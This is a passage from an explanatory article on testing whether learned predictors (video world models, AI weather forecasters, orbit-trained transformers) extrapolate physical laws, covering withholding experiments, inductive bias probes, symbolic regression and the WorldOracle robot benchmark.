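The next experiments tested which kinds of similarity to the training videos matter most. The training videos paired two attributes, for example red balls and blue squares, and the test videos swapped them. In all 1,400 test cases, the model changed the shape to match the colour, turning blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls. Repeating the experiment with other pairs of attributes gave a ranking in which colour overrode size, size overrode speed, and speed overrode shape. If fast balls had always been blue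 in training, a slow blue ball sped up.

The researchers suspect that the ranking depends on how many pixels would have to change. Recolouring an object alters nearly all of its pixels, while turning a ball into a square alters only the corners. When they tested a blue ball and a red ring, where changing the shape means filling in the hole, colour no longer took priority over shape every time. This is only one variant, but whatever the explanation, a robot's forecasts may follow colour if colour and weight go together in its training data.

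### New combinations of familiar objects

Results were much better for unseen combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used the simulator behind the PHYRE puzzles, with eight types of object such as jars, bars and groups of balls. Each scene contained a red ball and four of the eight types, which gives 70 possible templates. They kept 10 templates for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos per template. Ten people judged on first impression whether the generated videos obeyed physical laws.

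| Training templates | Abnormal videos, familiar templates | Abnormal videos, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The total number of videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the table does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But only 3% of the 6-template model's videos of familiar templates were abnormal, so it had enough data for those. Its templates included every pair of object types, yet two thirds of its videos of new combinations were abnormal. Model size also mattered, as a smaller model trained on 60 templates produced 24% abnormal videos.

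These percentages measure whether a video looks plausible, which is easier to achieve than correctness. Kang and colleagues show a case where a difference of about a pixel determines whether a ball fits through a gap. The generated video can look natural but show the wrong outcome, so its plausibility doesn't help a robot that needs to know whether the ball will get through.

### Large pretrained video models

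All of these models were small and trained from scratch on simple shapes against plain backgrounds. Kang and colleagues chose this setup so they would know exactly what was in the training data. They also fine-tuned one pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion, on the constant-speed task. Its errors were 0.051 in range and 0.908 out of range, both higher than those of their own mid-sized model. They attribute this to the difference between internet video and their bare test scenes.

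Later work partly supports this. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites Kang's study and a second by Huberman and colleagues as evidence that larger video models still fail to extrapolate basic mechanics and copy the nearest familiar example. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) examined image generators that draw circles of a requested size. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 succeeded from 5 to 18, and one trained on 5 to 20 succeeded from 3 to 24. Both models extrapolated somewhat, but the limits moved with the training range, and large circles beyond those limits came out square.

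Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, report the clearest contrary result. They adapted six large pretrained video models to generate 12 seconds of a lamp swinging from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake, given the first frame and the ceiling's motion. They trained the models on 5,206 simulated videos, with pendulum lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 m. Longer pendulums swing more slowly, so the researchers could work out the length implied by each generated swing.

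The researchers then tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m. Models that copied the nearest training case should have produced swings matching lengths of 0.81 and 1.51 m. For three of the six models, the length calculated from the swing was beyond the training range in the right direction in all 36 tests, and for a fourth it was in at least 33. The best model, Wan, had a median error of at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away. The researchers had also given the models wrong numbers for the length, so the models must have used the image to determine it.

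Two comparison models were trained from scratch on the same videos. On new cases from the validation set, which stayed within the training range, their errors were about half of Wan's. But their recovered lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of the 36 tests, and when three objects hung from the ceiling, both models drew a single object in the middle. Choosing a model by its in-range error would therefore have meant choosing one that did worse outside that range.

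Pretraining on a lot of varied video therefore seems to help with extrapolation. It is unclear why it didn't help Stable Video Diffusion. That model is older, and the lamp study left its own model's pretrained weights unchanged and trained only small additions, which may have preserved more of what the model had learned. The lamp study also went at most 17% beyond the training range, whereas Kang's fastest balls were 50% beyond it. Nobody can say what was in the internet video used for pretraining, so a 1.76 m pendulum may not have been new to the model even though it was absent from the adaptation data.

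Other withheld conditions still caused failures. When the first frame showed the lamp held out at 60° and about to swing, two of the models kept it motionless in every test, although it swung normally if they were first given two seconds of motion. In a separate test of a block rocking on the floor, the best model's simulated block lost at most about a third of the speed it should have lost at each impact. This is worrying for robots, since most of what they do involves contact.

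Pretrained models also don't always combine events correctly. *Motion Without State* (2026) tested nine of them on scenes where an object bounces off one deflector and scenes where it bounces off three in a row. The open-weight models never produced the right sequence of three contacts, and the closed models produced it in 12 to 24% of their videos. Seven models kept the scene intact. When the prompt named the tray where the object should end up, six of those seven put it there in 98 to 100% of videos. With a neutral prompt, arrivals fell by 33 to 96 percentage points. A withholding test on such a model should therefore use a prompt that doesn't give the answer.

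### Cyclones that the model had never seen

Weather forecasting allows this test on a real physical system, with decades of records and strong physics-based models for comparison. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the top three of five categories.

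The cut also removed a quarter of the data, which could by itself make the predictions worse. So the researchers trained a control version on data that kept all the strong cyclones but left out a random quarter of the samples. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The full version and the control both forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The version trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa, whereas Category 5 begins at about 970 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. All three versions were about equally accurate for ordinary weather, so an average score would have hidden the difference. The error was also dangerous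 because the forecast showed a moderate storm in place of a devastating one, with no sign that anything was wrong.

The training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help despite their low pressure, because they were a different kind of storm. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while storms further from the equator work differently. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model could still forecast some of them there, apparently because it had learned from the same kind of storm in the other ocean.

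### Record heat and the choice of score

Weather records can test a predictor on conditions left out of its training, because by definition nothing in the training years was as extreme at that place and time of year. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected about 163,000 heat records from 2020, plus cold and wind records. They compared three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were better than HRES on average temperature, but HRES was better on records at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the highest value in training.

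Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, think this comparison was unfair. Training on squared error leads a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 40°C are equally likely, a forecast of 38°C minimizes the expected squared error, so such a model will seldom forecast a record even if it has learned the correct probabilities. HRES computes one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast the extreme. They therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for two AI ensembles.

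That result has limits. A simple statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, although the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. The ranking became inconsistent when the forecasts were compared with a different reconstruction of the 2022 weather. The AI ensembles led again when compared with weather station measurements, but both kinds of forecast missed over half the records. The study covers one variable in one year, and its researchers say it doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation.

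Which model wins can also depend on the score. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the first author of the study of records, compared three AI models with HRES on the same cases. HRES tended to win when they counted only the occasions when a record fell, while the AI models generally won on scores that also penalise false alarms. Counting only observed extremes has a known flaw, called the forecaster's dilemma, because someone who predicts a record every day never misses one. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had anticipated this problem and also selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome. HRES still came out ahead.

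The cyclone experiment and the good results on heat are compatible. A record temperature for London may be ordinary for a summer afternoon in Madrid, so a model trained on the whole world can have many similar cases even when the local record is new. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, calls this translocation. Cyclone forecasts can also be excellent if the training data include strong cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model trained partly on a worldwide database of past cyclones. Its forecasts for storms from 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data worldwide, and only that kind of removal tests how a model forecasts them without similar cases to learn from.

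### Choosing what to withhold for a robot

A robot task has far more conditions than anyone can test. Kang and colleagues mention object speed, joint positions, camera angle, background and the goal of the task, all of which vary continuously and in combination. The best starting point is the difference between the recordings and the intended use. Take an arm that pushes cups across tables. Its recordings go up to 0.5 m/s, and its owners want to run it at 0.8. A test plan might look like this:

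| What varies | Train on | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Push speed | up to 0.3 m/s | 0.3 to 0.5 m/s |
| Surface | smooth tables | rubber mat |
| Colour and weight | light red cups, heavy blue cups | heavy red cups, light blue cups |
| Speed and surface | fast on wood, slow on laminate | fast on laminate |

The first row imitates the planned step on a smaller scale, since going from 0.3 to 0.5 is about the same proportional increase as going from 0.5 to 0.8. If the forecasts fail here, the owners should not expect them to work at 0.8. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because something new may happen at higher speeds. It helps to plot the error against the distance beyond the training range, as in the study of weather records, because a steadily growing error is a warning sign that a single average can hide.

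The surface matters because friction can change the kind of motion as well as its extent. A cup sliding to a halt starts to tip over its front edge if the coefficient of friction μ is greater than r/h, where r is the radius of its base and h is the height of its centre of mass. For a cup with r = 3 cm and h = 5 cm, the limit is 0.6. Training data from smooth tables with μ around 0.3 contain no tipping, so good forecasts on those tables, even for unseen speeds, are not evidence that the predictor will work on a rubber mat. An engineer who knows roughly where such changes occur should put the boundary of the withheld range there. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) used a comparable list of conditions for its simulated scenes, with higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and altered friction. The acceleration error of a fine-tuned video model nearly doubled in this test.

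The colour row follows from the attribute swaps. This test needs only a few repainted cups, and it can reveal a forecast that depends on appearance. Each object and each recording session should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If clips from the same session are in both, the test cases will have near-copies in the training data, and the result will look too good.

The engineer should also select test cases by their starting conditions, regardless of outcome. If the engineer tests only pushes that knocked the cup off, a predictor that always forecasts a fall will get a perfect score. To check whether a larger error comes from the missing conditions or just from having less data, the engineer can train another predictor with the same number of recordings removed at random, as in the cyclone experiment.

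After the test, the engineer will probably retrain on all the recordings, because the withheld pushes are valuable data. The robot then runs on a predictor that hasn't been tested, so the result has to hold for the training method, not just for the network that was tested. Near the edge of the range, success can depend on the random seed. In the experiment with circles, three training runs that differed only in their seed all succeeded at radius 24, two at 25, one at 26 and none from 27 upwards.

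## Testing whether a predictor has learned the law

A withholding test only covers the conditions somebody thought to withhold. If the engineer could show that her predictor has learned the physical law, she could rely on it under many more conditions, as she relies on the braking formula at 30 m/s. Accurate forecasts alone can't show this, because very different methods can produce the same forecasts.

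The standard example is planetary motion. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone who fits such an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict where it will be for years ahead. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For an undisturbed planet, the two methods agree. But suppose something suddenly makes a planet on a circular orbit move 10% faster. Newton's law gives the new orbit at once. It reaches out to 1.53 times the old distance from the sun, and one circuit takes 1.42 times as long. Someone who continues the old curve will expect the planet back too early, and can't fit a new ellipse until the planet has traced out part of it. The ellipse also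 gives no answer to questions about anything except position, such as how hard the sun pulls.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a predictor by giving it new questions. A learner with only a few examples has to fill in the rest, and its tendency to do so in one way rather than another is its *inductive bias*. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics from orbits should use masses, distances and velocities when given a new problem about those orbits. The test has four steps.

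1. Write down the state that the law uses, so that it is clear which inputs share a state.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. The outputs can otherwise be arbitrary.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the predictor on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Give every copy inputs from outside its dataset, and compare its answers for pairs of inputs.

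The test checks whether the answers depend on the state. It does not score accuracy, since many rules fit a few examples and step 4 therefore has no single correct answer.

The simplest case has a finite number of states and two possible outputs. Imagine a counter on the first of five squares in a row. The input is a list of moves: left, right or stay. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, so they lead to the same state. Each made-up dataset gives every square a random label, 0 or 1. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m̂_D(x) the answer of the copy trained on dataset D. The two measures, over random pairs of inputs and random datasets, are

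$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big)$$

R-IB (R for *respecting* state) measures how often the predictor gives the same label to two lists ending on the same square. D-IB (D for *distinguishing* states) measures how often it gives different labels to lists ending on different squares. Both scores are needed because a predictor that always outputs 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. With random labels, two squares share a label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of only 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

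They first trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next move on the five squares. Its top prediction was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

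The Othello results also suggest that the networks had instead learned to distinguish boards mainly by which next moves were legal. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but allowed exactly the right moves, which was all that predicting moves had required. Similarly, a video model trained to predict the next frames doesn't need to track a quantity that doesn't affect those frames. The networks that scored better on the probe also tended to do better when fine-tuned for new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

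### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving round a sun. Its position forecasts for solar systems it had never seen had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

Physical states vary continuously, so two inputs rarely have exactly the same state. The researchers therefore checked whether inputs with similar states got similar answers. Their standard for comparison was a simple model with direct access to the true state. They made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned transformers often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same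 state.

The researchers next tested whether the transformer could predict force. They fine-tuned it on the true force at 1% of the recorded points in our solar system and had it predict the force everywhere else. Its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems and looked for a formula that described its predictions. They used *symbolic regression*, which searches a huge number of formulas for one that fits the data well without being too complicated. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance r. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

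The formulas don't show what the network computes, because the search always returns something, even if it is nonsense when no simple formula fits. A control experiment makes the result convincing. The researchers gave the same force data to a predictor that looks up the two most similar known cases, judging similarity by the true state. The search recovered Newton's law from that predictor's answers in all five samples, so the data were sufficient and the search was able to find the law. The control was also a pattern-based predictor, of the simplest kind, and it succeeded because it compared cases by the right quantities, which the transformer apparently did not.

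An easier version with two bodies of similar mass gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which the pull at least weakens with distance. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, and most of the values the models filled in were inaccurate. The test was small, and the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

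### Getting a transformer to compute the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this failure and corrected it on a simpler set of orbits with three changes.

The first concerns how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These are random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins begin with no more in common than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues checked how much of the spatial map the trained network had recovered by using a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers with weights fitted to match a known quantity. The R² for position was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately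 can't compute a force that depends on distance. Using fewer bins helps. In a simplified test with waves, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much training data to recover an equally good map. Liu and colleagues preferred to drop the bins and enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

That caused a new problem, because small errors grew quickly in a rollout and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change was to add random errors to the past positions during training while still requiring the correct next position. This taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs, like those from its own rollouts. A moderate amount of noise worked best. The effect of noise also explains why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better than plain numbers. Liu and colleagues found the same when they trained without noise on a lot of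 data.

With these two changes the forecasts were good, but the network worked like Kepler, predicting from the shape of the orbit rather than from the force. When it could see 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. The third change limited the network to the last two positions. The probes then recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

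Newton's law shows why two positions are enough. Over a short time step Δt, it gives approximately

$$\vec r_{t+\Delta t} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-\Delta t} - \frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third is the sun's pull. The pull is the only part that the network can't get by adding and subtracting its inputs.

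Vafa and colleagues point out that several different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and a linear probe can't show which one the network uses. This general objection is weaker here because it is hard to see how a network with only two positions as its history could forecast well without using something close to the force.

The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes the researchers' assumptions as general and containing little knowledge of the law. That is fair for the first two changes. But the researchers chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs exactly two, and they looked for the force because they knew it was there. All their simulated suns also had the same mass, so the network could not learn how the force depends on the sun's mass.

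The short window would be a bad choice for many robot tasks. Two positions of a sliding cup give its speed, but it takes a third to show how fast the cup is slowing down, and so how much friction there is. On a table with unknown friction, a predictor that sees only two positions could not forecast the cup's motion correctly, however well it had learned the law.

The Newtonian network also predicted less accurately. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a force computed from two, so longer windows gave more accurate rollouts. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces will do better far outside its training data.

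### Extracting the formula from a network

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) recovered Newton's formula from a neural network three years before the transformer failed. It used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. The method built on one from *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which treats bodies as points in a network and their interactions as the links.

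Within the program, a learned function takes the displacement between two bodies and a learned number for each, and outputs a vector. The program applies this vector to one body and the opposite vector to the other. It then adds the vectors acting on each body and divides the sum by that body's learned number. Training adjusts the function and the learned numbers until the results match the recorded accelerations. Because of this design, the vector has to act as a force and the learned number as a mass.

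Lemos and colleagues then ran a symbolic regression on the part that handles pairs. The search tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

$$\vec F = -\frac{G\,M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

which is Newton's law written with directions. The formula made better forecasts than the network it came from, whose rollouts began to drift after several months. The learned masses were off by an average of 9.1%. When the researchers put the formula in place of the network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%, and the rollouts were as good as those from Newtonian gravity with the true masses.

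The transformer had to learn everything from sequences of positions, but this program started with a large part of mechanics. The researchers built in Newton's second and third laws, rotated the data at random so that no direction would be special, and entered distances as logarithms to make learning easier. The program still had to discover how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not have been possible without such assumptions. But similar methods have produced at least one new result. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a formula, extracted from a network trained on cosmological simulations, that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass nearby.

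Even with the right law, some physical quantities can remain uncertain. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a predictor can estimate that mass only from the planet's pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and the estimates of their masses were inaccurate. These errors hardly affect forecasts of planetary orbits, but they would affect a forecast for a spacecraft passing close to Mercury.

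### Which parts of the pendulum law video models learned

One can also take a law apart and test whether forecasts obey each part. Li and colleagues did this in their study of the lamp under a shaking ceiling. If θ is the lamp's angle from the vertical and u the position of the ceiling, the motion follows

$$\ddot\theta + 2\zeta\omega\dot\theta + \omega^2\sin\theta = -\frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta$$

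where L is the effective length of the pendulum, ω = √(g/L) sets its natural rhythm and ζ describes how quickly the swing dies down. The training compared generated videos with simulated ones and contained no term for this equation. The researchers tested three parts of the physics in six adapted video models.

| Part of the physics | What it does to the lamp | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
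| Linear response | The swing is largest when the ceiling shakes in the lamp's own rhythm | 6 of 6 |
| Rigid rod | The lamp stays on a circle, so it rises at both ends of the swing | 5 of 6 |
| Softening | Wide swings take longer than narrow ones | 5 of 6 after two seconds of motion, 1 of 6 from a single picture |

Softening is the most interesting of these. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the period of a swing is the same whatever its width. At larger angles sin θ is smaller than θ, so the force pulling the lamp back is weaker than in the linear approximation. With no shaking, the period is

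$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

where θ₀ is the release angle in radians and T_n the period of a very small swing. From 60° the period is 7.1% longer than from 10°. The training videos contained very little of this effect. It accounted for only 0.74% as much squared displacement as the swing itself, and only 1% of the two-second training clips had swings beyond 45°.

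To check whether the models had copied the period from the two seconds of motion they were shown, the researchers showed them a false history in which the lamp swung with the same period however wide the swing. The models still made wide swings slower, by nearly as much as before. In another test, the researchers changed the ceiling's motion halfway through the video, in ways that no training example contained. Five of the models followed at least 53 of 63 such changes accurately.

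When the models got only one picture of the lamp held out at a wide angle, five of them failed, including the two that left it motionless at 60°. Some shrank the swing or gave it a constant period, and three mostly made the swing grow, which is impossible unless something pushes the lamp. Only Wan reproduced the softening, and only in three of four random seeds. One picture shows the lamp's position but not its velocity, so a model has to infer that the lamp starts from rest. Four of the five that failed did well after two seconds of motion, so those four had learned the law but started from the wrong state. The forecast is equally useless to a robot whether the law or the starting state is wrong, but a wrong starting state may be easy to fix by supplying more frames.

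Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the predicted motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the model. This standard is weaker than the one Vafa and colleagues use, and a network that predicts planetary motion by fitting ellipses could meet it. The two comparison models trained from scratch also show the standard's limits. Both reproduced the softening when given two seconds of motion, but neither could keep the lamp's shape when given a single picture at 45° or 60°.

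A forecast can also obey the law and still be inaccurate. When the researchers removed some small added components from a trained version of Wan, its error grew by a factor of 4.5, but it still passed all three tests. Most of the extra error came from the lamp swinging as if the pendulum were 10% shorter. This is the same kind of mistake as using the braking formula with the wrong friction.

### Answering questions and predicting outcomes

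Vision-language models take images or video and answer in words, so one way to test their grasp of physics is to ask them about it. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, checked whether good answers to such questions go with good predictions. They showed six models 2,110 videos that stopped early and asked whether an object would reach its goal. They also asked two questions about each video to test physical understanding, one about how the object would move and one about spatial relationships.

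| Model | Correct outcome when both physics answers were right | Correct outcome when at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 60.1% | 48.6% |
| VideoLLaVA-7B | 58.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 54.4% |
| VideoLLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| InternVL-4B | 47.8% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0% | 51.7% |

Answering the physics questions correctly made a clear difference to outcome predictions for two models and almost none for the others. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often reach the right answer by shortcuts. But most of these scores are close to the 50% that guessing would get on a yes-or-no question, and if a model is mostly guessing the outcome, its other knowledge can't make much difference. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the study can't show whether the two abilities are related in a model that predicts well.

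Studies from 2026 still find gaps between different kinds of physical knowledge. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 scored highest on centre of mass and on levers (70% on each), while o4-mini scored highest on Newton's first law (85%). Success in one area of mechanics is therefore weak evidence of success in another. *NICE FACT* (2026) asked models to choose the physical law that applies to a question about motion. All scored below 40% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong choices. The models' numerical answers became less accurate when the researchers told them to reason from the law they had chosen.

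Another test is whether a model can tell what information it lacks. In *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), six open models saw the result of one experiment, such as how far a block had coasted. They had to either answer a question about a new trial or choose the further measurement that would settle it with the least effort, such as the block's mass or friction. The best model made both decisions correctly for only 5.9% of image pairs. A robot needs this ability to decide whether to test a surface before pushing a cup across it, and a score for final answers does not measure it.

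Video models can also display a quantity without using it. *Apple-$\pi$* (2026) describes a video that kept the arrow marking an object's initial velocity but showed the object moving along the wrong path.

### What to conclude from a pass or a fail

| Test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias probe | The predictor sorts new cases by the quantities in the law, so it will probably adapt well to related tasks | It sorts them by something else, though its forecasts may be excellent in-distribution |
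| Linear probe | The quantity is present inside the predictor, but the forecast may not depend on it | The quantity is absent, or present in a form that a weighted sum can't read |
| Symbolic regression | If every sample gives the same formula and it fits well, the engineer can use the formula instead of the network | Very little, unless the same search succeeds on a control that has the true state |
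| Test of one part of the law | Forecasts obey that part over the tested range, given the same kind of input | The law or the starting state is wrong, and a longer history may show which |
| Questions about physics | Weak evidence at best that the model predicts well | Weak evidence at best that it predicts badly |

For a video model that forecasts pushed cups, the easiest test is whether sliding distance depends correctly on speed, because this needs no new recordings of outcomes. A cup that starts at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction, so doubling its speed on the same table should quadruple the distance. The engineer can generate forecasts for 0.2 and 0.4 m/s and compare the two distances. If the ratio is far from four, she should not trust the model at other speeds. If it is close to four, the forecasts may still have the wrong friction. When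 the real coefficient is half what the forecasts imply, the real cup slides twice as far as predicted at both speeds, and the ratio is still four.

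## Comparing forecasts with recorded real runs

Only real pushes can show whether a video model predicts the effects of friction correctly. The engineer can use four steps to compare the model's forecasts with recordings of earlier pushes.

1. Record real runs. Save what the cameras saw at the start, every command the robot received, and what happened. Keep these runs out of the training data.
2. Give the predictor the start of each run and the same commands, but nothing from later in the run.
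3. Let it produce the whole rollout without any correction.
4. Ask the same question about the rollout and the recording, for example whether the cup ended up on the table or on the floor, and count how often the answers differ.

The question in step 4 has to be about the outcome, because a realistic video can show the wrong outcome. It also helps to repeat some of the pushes. If the same push, done twice, leaves the cup in places 2 cm apart, we can't expect a predictor to do better than that.

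### Why the recordings need failures

People usually record robot demonstrations to show how to do a task, so failures are rare in the data. A model trained on this data may learn that a gripper always picks something up when it closes. That model will score 100% if the test recordings contain only successes, but 60% if 40% of the recorded attempts failed.

The total score can mislead even when the recordings include failures. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded pushes knocked the cup off the table. A predictor that always forecasts a safe stop is right 90 times. Another predictor correctly forecasts 9 of the 10 falls but also raises 14 false alarms, so it is right only 85 times. The second predictor is still far more useful for preventing falls. The engineer should count the errors on failed and successful runs separately.

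### WorldOracle

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to test seven world models that predict video from a starting image and a series of movements. Its 335 recorded episodes show fruit picking, towel hanging, water pouring, and drawers being opened and closed. A learned policy controlled the robot in 60 of them. In the other 275, a person either operated a robot by remote control or did the task by hand. These 275 episodes last about two minutes each and contain several attempts, about 40% of which failed, for example because the gripper closed on nothing or a towel fell.

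In one of the fruit-picking attempts, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the predicted video shows it picking the fruit up. The video looks convincing, and the arm in it moves as instructed. A robot that chose its movements from this forecast would attempt a grasp that fails.

The benchmark has four measures, each with a maximum of 100.

- *Physical state correctness* scores the outcome. GPT-5.5 looks at the real image from the end of each attempt and writes short statements about it, such as which towel is on the rack. It then judges whether each statement is also true of the predicted image.
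- *Interaction spatial alignment* scores the positions of the arm and the objects throughout the run. Software matches features between the real and predicted images and measures how far apart they are. A typical distance of up to 30 pixels costs nothing, while 150 pixels or more gives a score of zero. Doubtful matches also lower the score.
- *Key interaction area fidelity* compares the appearance of the arm and the objects and ignores the background.
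- *Multi-view action coherence* scores the position of the arm from three cameras at once, for models that generate all three views.

The overall score for a single camera averages every measure except multi-view coherence. The table gives results for the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, operated by people. Two of the seven models are missing because they were run only on the human-hand test.

| Model | Outcome, full episodes | Position, full episodes | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episodes |
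|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 60.26 | 73.49 | 73.86 | 63.33 |
| Cosmos 3 | 33.43 | 25.26 | 53.99 | 26.60 |
| DreamDojo | 37.97 | 18.10 | 50.56 | 27.08 |
| Ctrl-World | 38.31 | 29.44 | 49.59 | 30.40 |
| IRASim | 42.06 | 37.60 | 49.20 | 35.04 |

GE-Sim 2.0 did better on position than on outcome, partly because the position score includes the arm, whose path follows almost directly from the commands the model receives. Forecasting what the fruit or the towel will do is harder. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but 45.4 for the objects. For IRASim, the scores were 78.8 and 29.1. In one drawer test, the predicted arm followed the real one well enough to score 80.8, but the outcome score was zero because the drawer stayed open in the video, whereas the real robot had closed it.

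Cosmos 3 fell from 53.99 over 30 seconds to 26.60 over full episodes, dropping from second place to last. The longer test reversed the order of the four models below GE-Sim 2.0, though several of the gaps between them are within the margin of error. A robot's owner should therefore test forecasts over the same length of time that the robot will use them.

GE-Sim 2.0 receives the planned arm positions as drawings aligned with the camera image, which may explain why it tracks the arm so well. Duan and colleagues caution that their comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in architecture, memory, earlier training and the robots they had trained on. GE-Sim 2.0 had already trained on an earlier AgiBot robot. On a different robot, YAM, its overall lead in the 30-second test shrank from about 20 points to about 7, and Cosmos 3 had the better outcome score over full episodes,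 62.85 against 49.37. Most of the researchers work at AgiBot or Nvidia, and both companies have models in the comparison.

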